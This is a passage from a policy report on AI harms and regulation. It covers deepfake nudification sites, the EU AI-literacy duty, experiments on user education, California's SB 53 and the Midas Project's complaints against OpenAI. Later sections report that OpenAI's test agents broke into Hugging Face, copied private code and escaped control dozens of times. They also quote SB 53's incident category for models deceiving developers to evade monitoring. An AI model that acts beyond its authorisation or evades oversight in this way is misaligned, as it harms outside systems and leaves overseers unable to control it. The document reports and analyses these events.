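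At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which has little control over downloaded copies. Companies the sites relied on, such as Cloudflare and Google, have more control over the sites, as does Meta, where one of the services behind them advertised.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have legal duties of their own. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and report that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, one in six of the women. Most of these women were counted because of an association, as the search found manipulated images of only eight members, all women (about 3% of the women in the Parliament). For 22 members, it found pages that put a biography or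 official portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, so a visitor can quickly make a fake image even if the page doesn't contain one yet.

Shultz and colleagues also point out that the US and UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. It is easy to check whether a platform met a deadline, but the clock starts only after someone finds the image and reports it. Victims usually have to do this themselves, and many of the sites hosting the images are small and offshore.

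### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

Companies also struggle to enforce rules on products that other people build with their models. OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT and offer them in a store, but its rules ban chatbots devoted to romantic relationships. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several of these chatbots. The rule was clear, and OpenAI could have found the violations with the same search.

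Rules on data were harder to check, but they were also poorly enforced. Some custom chatbots use add-ons that send information to outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 chatbots and 4,592 add-ons and found that several add-ons gathered passwords or other sensitive data that OpenAI forbids them to collect. Only 5.8% of add-ons clearly disclosed what they collected.

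OpenAI requires add-ons to link to a privacy policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found accessible policies for 92 of 109 web domains. Most of the remaining links were broken or led to an ordinary homepage, and one was a placeholder the builder had never replaced. Since OpenAI didn't review the content, a builder could satisfy the rule with a link to almost anything. These studies show how builders can comply with a rule only on paper, though OpenAI may have tightened its checks since then.

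### The rule, the design or the enforcement

Grok's design seems more to blame than poor enforcement, which was the main problem in OpenAI's store. xAI's rule could have been broader, but it already covered pornographic pictures of real people, and better wording would not have stopped Grok from making them. X's first two restrictions did not change Grok's behaviour. X tried to change it with the third, within days of Ofcom's letter, and could have tried before it let the public edit photographs of strangers.

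Honest users would have lost little. Someone might want to see themselves in different swimwear, but losing that option is minor compared with the harm to a person whose classmates circulate a fake nude of them.

The companies also had little capacity to notice the problem. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By a separate estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users late that year, or roughly 28 to 42 million per team member. X's own moderators presumably did some of the work, so the true ratio may be lower.

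X's risk assessments didn't help either. The DSA requires X to publish them every year, but none of the three so far has assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged the controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. The Commission has yet to rule on this, but the reports are of little use for preventing harm if a platform can leave out its riskiest feature.

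It is less clear whether the weak safeguards were an oversight. Vergnolle believes the companies removed them or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". xAI had already given Grok's video tool a "spicy mode", which supports her view. She also cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The suspicion is unproven, but if it is correct, better advice about safe design would have made little difference, and only a penalty larger than the gain would have given X a reason to act sooner.

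The nudification sites are a clearer case because they sell fake nudes of people. Their operators won't fix the design voluntarily, and any usage policy they publish is a formality. Regulators can fine the operators they can find, but if a site is anonymous and based abroad, it may be quicker to get web hosts, search engines and payment providers to stop serving it.

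## User education: the EU's AI-literacy duty

Lessons about AI would have stopped few of the people who used Grok to undress strangers, because they knew what they were doing. Education can do more for well-meaning users who make mistakes, such as an employee who pastes a chatbot's invented figures into a report. From 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations to see that people working with AI for them had enough "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

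### What Article 4 required

The duty applied from 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them in their work. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), both had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others operating AI on their behalf had sufficient AI literacy. The measures had to suit what those people already knew, the setting, and the people on whom the organisation would use the system.

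A pharmacy chain with a chatbot would therefore have had to train the pharmacists who take over its difficult questions, but not customers asking it about painkillers at home, even though those customers may need the help more.

The Act doesn't say how much literacy is sufficient, and interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* notes that the European Commission chose not to define it more closely. The Commission did publish some guidance in May 2025. Its questions and answers, European Commission's *AI Literacy*, set out a minimum. An organisation should:

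- give its people a general understanding of what AI is, how it works and which systems the organisation uses;
- consider whether it develops AI or only uses it;
- consider what staff need to know about the risks of each system;
- fit the training to the staff's knowledge and the system's purpose.

Even a firm whose staff only used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to tell them about hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. Cabral (2025) reads the law more narrowly. He argues that Article 4 can't apply to a system if the Act attaches no other rights or obligations to it, because the Act's definition of literacy would then have nothing to refer to.

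The Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. But it did not require a certificate or a particular course, and it accepted an internal record of the training as documentation. It also did not require companies to test what employees knew, so a company could follow all of this advice without finding out whether its staff had learned anything.

National market surveillance authorities were due to start enforcing the duty in August 2026. Penalties depended on national law, because the AI Act's own list of fines does not mention Article 4. The Commission thought a penalty was more likely if poor training had led to an incident. Anyone harmed might also sue under national law, though the Act created no right to compensation. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks and now AI, warned in *AI literacy* that poor literacy could count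 as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it led to harm. It recommended keeping good records as proof of compliance.

### How the Omnibus weakened it

In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the duty from companies. Under the proposed text, the Commission and member states would only "encourage" literacy (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2025). According to Aholainen's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament and data protection authorities objected to releasing organisations from a direct obligation, while the Council supported the Commission. The final text is a compromise.

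| | Original Article 4 | Commission's proposal | In force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Take measures to ensure sufficient literacy, as far as they can | No direct duty | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
| Level staff must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | None | None that the company must guarantee for any individual |
| Duty on the Commission and member states | None in this article | Encourage companies | Support companies, with published examples of how to comply |

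The recitals of the amending regulation give two reasons for the change. Companies and other interested parties had told the EU that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it burdened smaller firms in particular. The EU adds that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The recital gives no figures for the burden and doesn't discuss whether the duty had made anyone better at using AI.

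The new wording took effect about a week before national authorities were due to begin enforcing the old one. An authority now has to show that a firm did too little, or that its training ignored the staff's needs and the setting, whereas under the old wording it could have argued that the staff knew too little. *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), a law firm's summary on Mondaq, says that in practice the duty means documenting training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. This makes it easy for firms to comply only on paper. Organisations that use high-risk systems, for example in recruitment or policing, will have stricter duties on staff competence from December 2027 at the earliest, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules.

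### What German companies did

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed companies about AI training before and after the duty began. The earlier figures come from *Jedes zweite Unternehmen ermöglicht KI-Fortbildungen* (2024). The later figures come from telephone interviews in the summer of 2025 with 604 companies of at least 20 employees. Bitkom describes these interviews in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) and breaks down the answers in a press release.

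| Who gets AI training | Published November 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 5% | 8% |
| Most employees | 16% | 21% |
| Selected employees | 28% | 25% |
| Nobody | 48% | 43% |

The fall in the last row is small enough to be due to chance if the two surveys were of similar size. The share of companies training all or most of their staff rose more clearly, from 21% to 29%. The law may have contributed, but the share of companies using AI also rose over the year, from 20% to 36%. A company that has just bought an AI system has reason to train its staff even without a legal duty.

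Nearly two-thirds of German companies did not use AI, so in principle all of the 43% that offered no training could have had no legal duty to offer it. However, employees may use AI without their employer's knowledge, and Bitkom's *Ein Fünftel wurde im Job zu KI geschult* (2025) notes that many use private AI apps for work. Its survey included 513 working people in March and April 2025. Of these, 20% had received AI training from their employer and 70% said their employer offered none.

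None of these surveys measured what the training taught or whether anybody worked differently afterwards. The Commission's repository of literacy programmes doesn't establish this either, because a programme's publication there doesn't mean it has been evaluated. The evidence on whether education makes people safer comes from experiments.

### Warnings about wrong answers

The easiest way to educate users is to put a line under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. This warning is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. It can also lead people to reject answers that are right.

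In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) randomly varied how a language model's advice appeared to 400 participants. The participants answered either logic questions from a law-school admission test or questions that required estimating quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that did not state the answer outright. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making the wrong choice.

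A warning can make users more cautious and still be of little use. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a warning makes users reject one answer in five regardless of quality. They avoid two wrong answers but also reject 18 right ones. The warning helps only if acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as losing a right one, which may be true for drug doses but isn't for dinner recipes.

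A warning works better if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Their overreliance fell but did not disappear. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Using this in a real product requires a model that can detect its own likely errors, so the improvement depends on engineering at least as much as on the user.

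### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave some secondary-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations. Like the disclaimers, it seems to have made people more suspicious in general.

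Even a course much longer than a single reading doesn't make people immune to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

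People who know more about AI may also misjudge how well they are doing with it. In the first of two studies in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Participants with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

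This is a correlation, and the participants rated their own literacy on a questionnaire. Someone who is overconfident about logic problems may be overconfident about AI too, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges. It still raises a problem for Article 4, because a company that checks its training by asking staff how well they understand AI might get the best scores from the employees who most need supervision.

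These experiments suggest that training should include practice on the actual task, with feedback about which answers were wrong. A lecture on how language models work gives an accountant little idea of which tax questions a particular assistant gets wrong. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, criticizes mandatory training on related grounds. It argues that courses tend to teach technical details of little practical relevance because there are few standard products and routines yet.

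### Recognising faces and voices

Training people to spot synthetic media has had better results, at least in the laboratory. In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 people in the United States. The lessons ranged from written tips to a game and repeated practice with feedback. The best improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by 13 percentage points, without making them distrust real ones.

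People's accuracy before training matters too. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 664 people. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability correctly identified 31% of the fake faces, which is worse than guessing. Those who had five minutes of training on common faults, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, identified 51%. This is a large improvement for such a short lesson, but it only brings people to about chance level.

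Lessons of this kind also go out of date. The faces came from StyleGAN3, an image generator released in 2021, and developers have a commercial reason to remove the faults the lesson describes. Fake voices seem even harder to detect. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners caught synthetic speech 73% of the time, and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Those listeners knew that some clips were fake, whereas a grandfather who gets a panicked call in his grandson's voice has no such warning and less time to think.

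Teaching him to hang up and call his grandson's usual number probably makes more sense. That works however good the imitation is, as long as he remembers to do it. The experiments above measured detection, so they don't show how many people would follow such a rule under pressure.

### Nineteen thousand employees and ten fake emails

Companies have taught staff about phishing for far longer than they have taught them about AI, and the best test of that training had sobering results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group in California. The employees received ten simulated phishing emails, and those who clicked on a bad link got either an immediate lesson, in one of several forms, or no lesson.

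The groups assigned to training failed on average only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently taken their annual security course were not detectably less likely to fail. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more than any training did. Fewer than 2% clicked on a link to reset an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy.

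Employees spent a minute or less on the lesson page in three-quarters of cases, and a third closed it at once. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

This trial is stronger evidence than the experiments on AI literacy in one important respect, because it measured what people did on an ordinary working day, when they weren't expecting a test. Most of the AI studies used volunteers who knew they were taking part in research. An online course that staff click through to satisfy Article 4 is much more like the hospital's annual training than like a laboratory lesson, so it probably works no better than that training did.

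The size of the effect carries over less directly, because a small improvement can be worth having for chatbot errors even where it is nearly worthless against an intruder. An attacker often needs only one password, so if 1,000 employees receive a phishing email and training cuts the number who click from 100 to 83, the attacker can still get in. Mistakes with chatbots mostly do harm individually, so preventing even some of them helps. If training cut the number of people who acted on a dangerous medical answer from 100 to 83, 17 people would be better off.

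### Who carries the burden

Critics of user education object that it moves responsibility from the company that made the product to the user, who is least able to bear it. The developer knows how often its model invents facts, can test it on thousands of questions, and can change it for everyone at once. A user sees one answer at a time and often asks because she doesn't know the subject. A warning costs the developer almost nothing, and after an accident the company can point out that it told her to check. Car makers used driver education in much the same way before Nader turned attention to the cars themselves.

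The evidence above supports much of this objection. Warnings and short lessons have modest effects, and the people who most need help, such as those who are ill, frightened or new to computers, are likely to benefit least. Where a technical barrier is available, it usually works better. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung compares training to making a moral appeal for drivers to buy parking tickets when the car park could install a barrier at the exit. A company worried about staff pasting patient records into a public chatbot can likewise block the upload.

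The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* argues, by contrast, that enforcement after the fact cannot replace a public that understands what AI can do and what to refuse. Its example, Grok, is a poor one because the women in the pictures had no decision to make, and better-informed users could have abused the tool more skilfully. The argument works better for errors that depend on something only the user knows.

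A chatbot may give a sound answer about a painkiller to a man who hasn't mentioned his blood thinner. The developer can and should train the model to ask about other medicines, but the man still has to answer correctly and notice if the advice doesn't fit his case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full text directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked.

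Some participants left out important details, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. Education might help with both, for example by teaching people to describe all their symptoms and to call a doctor about certain signs whatever the chatbot says. Better design might help just as much, and newer models may ask better questions than the 2024 models in the trial. The trial tested neither remedy, but it does show that a model's accuracy when tested on its own is a poor guide to what a patient will do. Developers also cannot make the final decision to go to hospital for the patient.

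Education can plausibly reduce harm when the user wants to avoid it and has the time and somewhere to check. An employee can look up a court case before citing it, keep confidential files out of a public chatbot, or confirm a payment request by phone. Education can do little about an AI agent that acts before anyone can read its logs. It helps a job applicant whom a company's software rejects only if it changes what the company's staff do with the result.

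Employers could test whether their training works by using the hospital's method. They could plant known errors in an assistant's answers during supervised exercises, then count how many errors trained and untrained staff catch and how many correct answers each group rejects. Article 4 does not require this, but the Commission still has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and it could include this one.

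## California's law on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. Each company decides most of what its framework contains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

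The year before, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required shutoff switches, cybersecurity protections and safety testing before release, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way Requiring AI Companies To Follow Safety*. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that he thought the bill too burdensome and convened a working group, whose advice partly shaped SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta and OpenAI at first lobbied against it.

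### Whom the law covers

The law applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500m in the previous year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the two groups different duties:

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
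|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about its own framework |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
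| Pay penalties of up to $1m per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller developer has to report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state would need some other law to punish a smaller one that failed to report.

A company can work out in advance whether its training run will cross the computing threshold, but such a threshold leaves out dangerous models trained with less computing power. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

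### A standard the company writes

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

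A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's parameters and the risks of using the model internally. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or require a model to pass a particular test.

The law gives companies a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks. If a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for weapons skills before release, then releases one without that testing, it has broken the law. A company that promised only to consider outside testing where appropriate probably hasn't broken the law if it does the same, although the danger is equal. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

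*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53's design. It argues that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

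The flexibility is useful because a company can revise its framework within weeks, whereas a statute from early 2025 would probably not have anticipated 1,200 agents coordinating on an improvised message board. The statute is much weaker on verification. It creates no inspectors and requires no audit, only a description of how companies use outside assessors. The state therefore depends largely on incident reports, employees who come forward and the attorney general's investigations.

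Ziosi and colleagues recognise some of these gaps. They say California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think the state's early decisions on how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will have effects for years. The report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

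### What the state gets to know

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
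- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face intrusion may not fit any category on this list. OpenAI's agents ran code on another company's production systems and copied private code, but nobody has reported injuries or a loss near $1bn. The intrusion could still count as deception, because the agents used a communication channel that OpenAI hadn't intended. But lawyers could dispute whether this deceived the company and whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's definition of an incident is too narrow, since it may not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident. Adding unauthorised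 access to other people's systems would fix most of the problem.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could learn about a model's risks from these summaries before its release, but the public won't see them because they, like the incident reports, are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish annual anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

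The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

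This matters because outsiders can read a company's framework but can't see whether the company follows it. The special protection doesn't cover an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, though California's general whistleblower law may apply to him.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His office will need them because the disputes so far have depended on technical details.

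### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI at least three times in 2026 of breaking the law. OpenAI disputes this. The first accusation came in February, days after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

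That framework requires extra safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Midas said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it.

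The system card has evidence for both sides. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, the multistage benchmark that Anthropic later used to compare its access tiers. A model can also improve without reaching the level that triggers a safeguard, and OpenAI says its internal advisers judged that this model hadn't reached that level.

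OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber skills were High, but treated them as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and left the safeguards off. If a company can choose case by case whether doubt counts for or against a safeguard, the state has little in its framework to enforce.

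SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. An honest misreading of the ambiguous framework might therefore be a defense against a charge of misleading the public, but not against a charge of non-compliance. If the system card materially changed what the framework required, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework and justify the change. OpenAI says it only clarified the original intent.

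Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought they were unambiguous. The California Legislature (2025) lists Encode as one of three organisations behind the bill, so he isn't neutral. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The later accusations concern a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which is based on Fortune's reporting, says OpenAI will assess each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a risk level from one to three in each. The levels determine which safeguards OpenAI has committed to apply. Midas says the company published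 none of these levels for its next major models.

| Model | What the framework promised | What Midas says happened | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Extra safeguards for high cyber risk | OpenAI released it without them | They also required long-range autonomy, which the model lacked |
| GPT-5.6 (preview in June, release in July) | A risk level in each of four categories | The system cards gave none | It complies with the law and assessed the model under the Preparedness Framework |
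| GPT-6 Astra (September) | The same | The same, with no separate assessment of loss of control | The same, with cyber risk rated "critical" |

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its work on the most severe risks, while the newer document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. This explanation is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for them on its older scale. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework reportedly has no separate category for it. Outsiders most needed to read about loss of control, because OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

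OpenAI may have assigned the missing levels without publishing them, in which case it may have breached the duty to summarise its assessments and their results. Or it may never have assigned them, which would suggest that it didn't follow the framework at all. The public documents don't show which happened, but an investigator with the company's records could find out quickly.

Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, said a violation would be embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The disputes also show that the law does some good. A small group could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases because both were public. Before SB 53, companies also published frameworks, but breaking one mostly risked bad publicity.

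### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

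Neither of the two legal grounds is a claim for penalties under SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), which describes the 31-page filing, doesn't mention SB 53 either. The state evidently didn't need SB 53 to bring a case about AI safety, though the law could still matter indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

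So far these are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Some of the underlying facts aren't in dispute.

| What the state alleges | What else is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for more than two days | OpenAI acknowledges the attack |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | The state says OpenAI told it so. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
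| The attack was foreseeable | OpenAI's own report says staff saw agents reach the internet in late May |
| OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested models | A court would have to compare its statements with its practices |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI denies this and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times |

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not all have been as serious. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. The state points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. That incident may well have been less severe than the Hugging Face attack and still serious enough to show that OpenAI's controls weren't working.

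OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He has a point, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged breaches too. But most of those breaches happened through a contractor's open connection, whereas OpenAI built the environment behind the Hugging Face attack and kept testing after several warnings. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. Similar failures at other companies might justify more lawsuits, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care.

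The nuisance claim seems harder to win. The known victims of the intrusion are companies and institutions, while the complaint relies partly on harm that hasn't happened, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that developers learn to protect people from dangerous models by testing them, though that defends testing in general more than an insecure test environment.

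### Why older law may be more useful

The text of SB 53 suggests why the state might prefer to sue under an older law. A claim that OpenAI had broken its framework would depend on how OpenAI worded it, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the attack. The main penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, whereas the state wants a judge to order changes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

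The fines could be large or trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named as defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If each of the 17,613 actions that Dubach counted in the Hugging Face attack were a violation, the total would be about $88m. The court could also reach a different total by counting misleading statements. A court order to fix the test environment would probably improve safety more than any of these fines.

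SB 53 says its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit existing remedies, so a company can't use compliance with its framework as a complete defence against a claim that it endangered the public. The state may also be able to use any specific promises OpenAI makes in a framework to help prove that the company's conduct fell short of what it told the public.

A lawsuit could also uncover facts that SB 53's reports haven't made public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state began a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September, and it says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. The replies included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to the complaint, which is quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Daniel Ho, a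 law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. If OpenAI settles early, much of that account may stay private.

Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. The injunction would restrict OpenAI much more than anything in SB 53 does.

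### Other states, the EU and the White House

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if the law's definition of a safety incident covers what happened and the company has noticed it. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, which California's law does not. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish whether the company had assigned the missing risk levels, without waiting for a lawsuit.

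The EU has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $20bn in revenue, 3% is $600m, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the Commission's long investigation of Grok under a different law shows that a large potential fine doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

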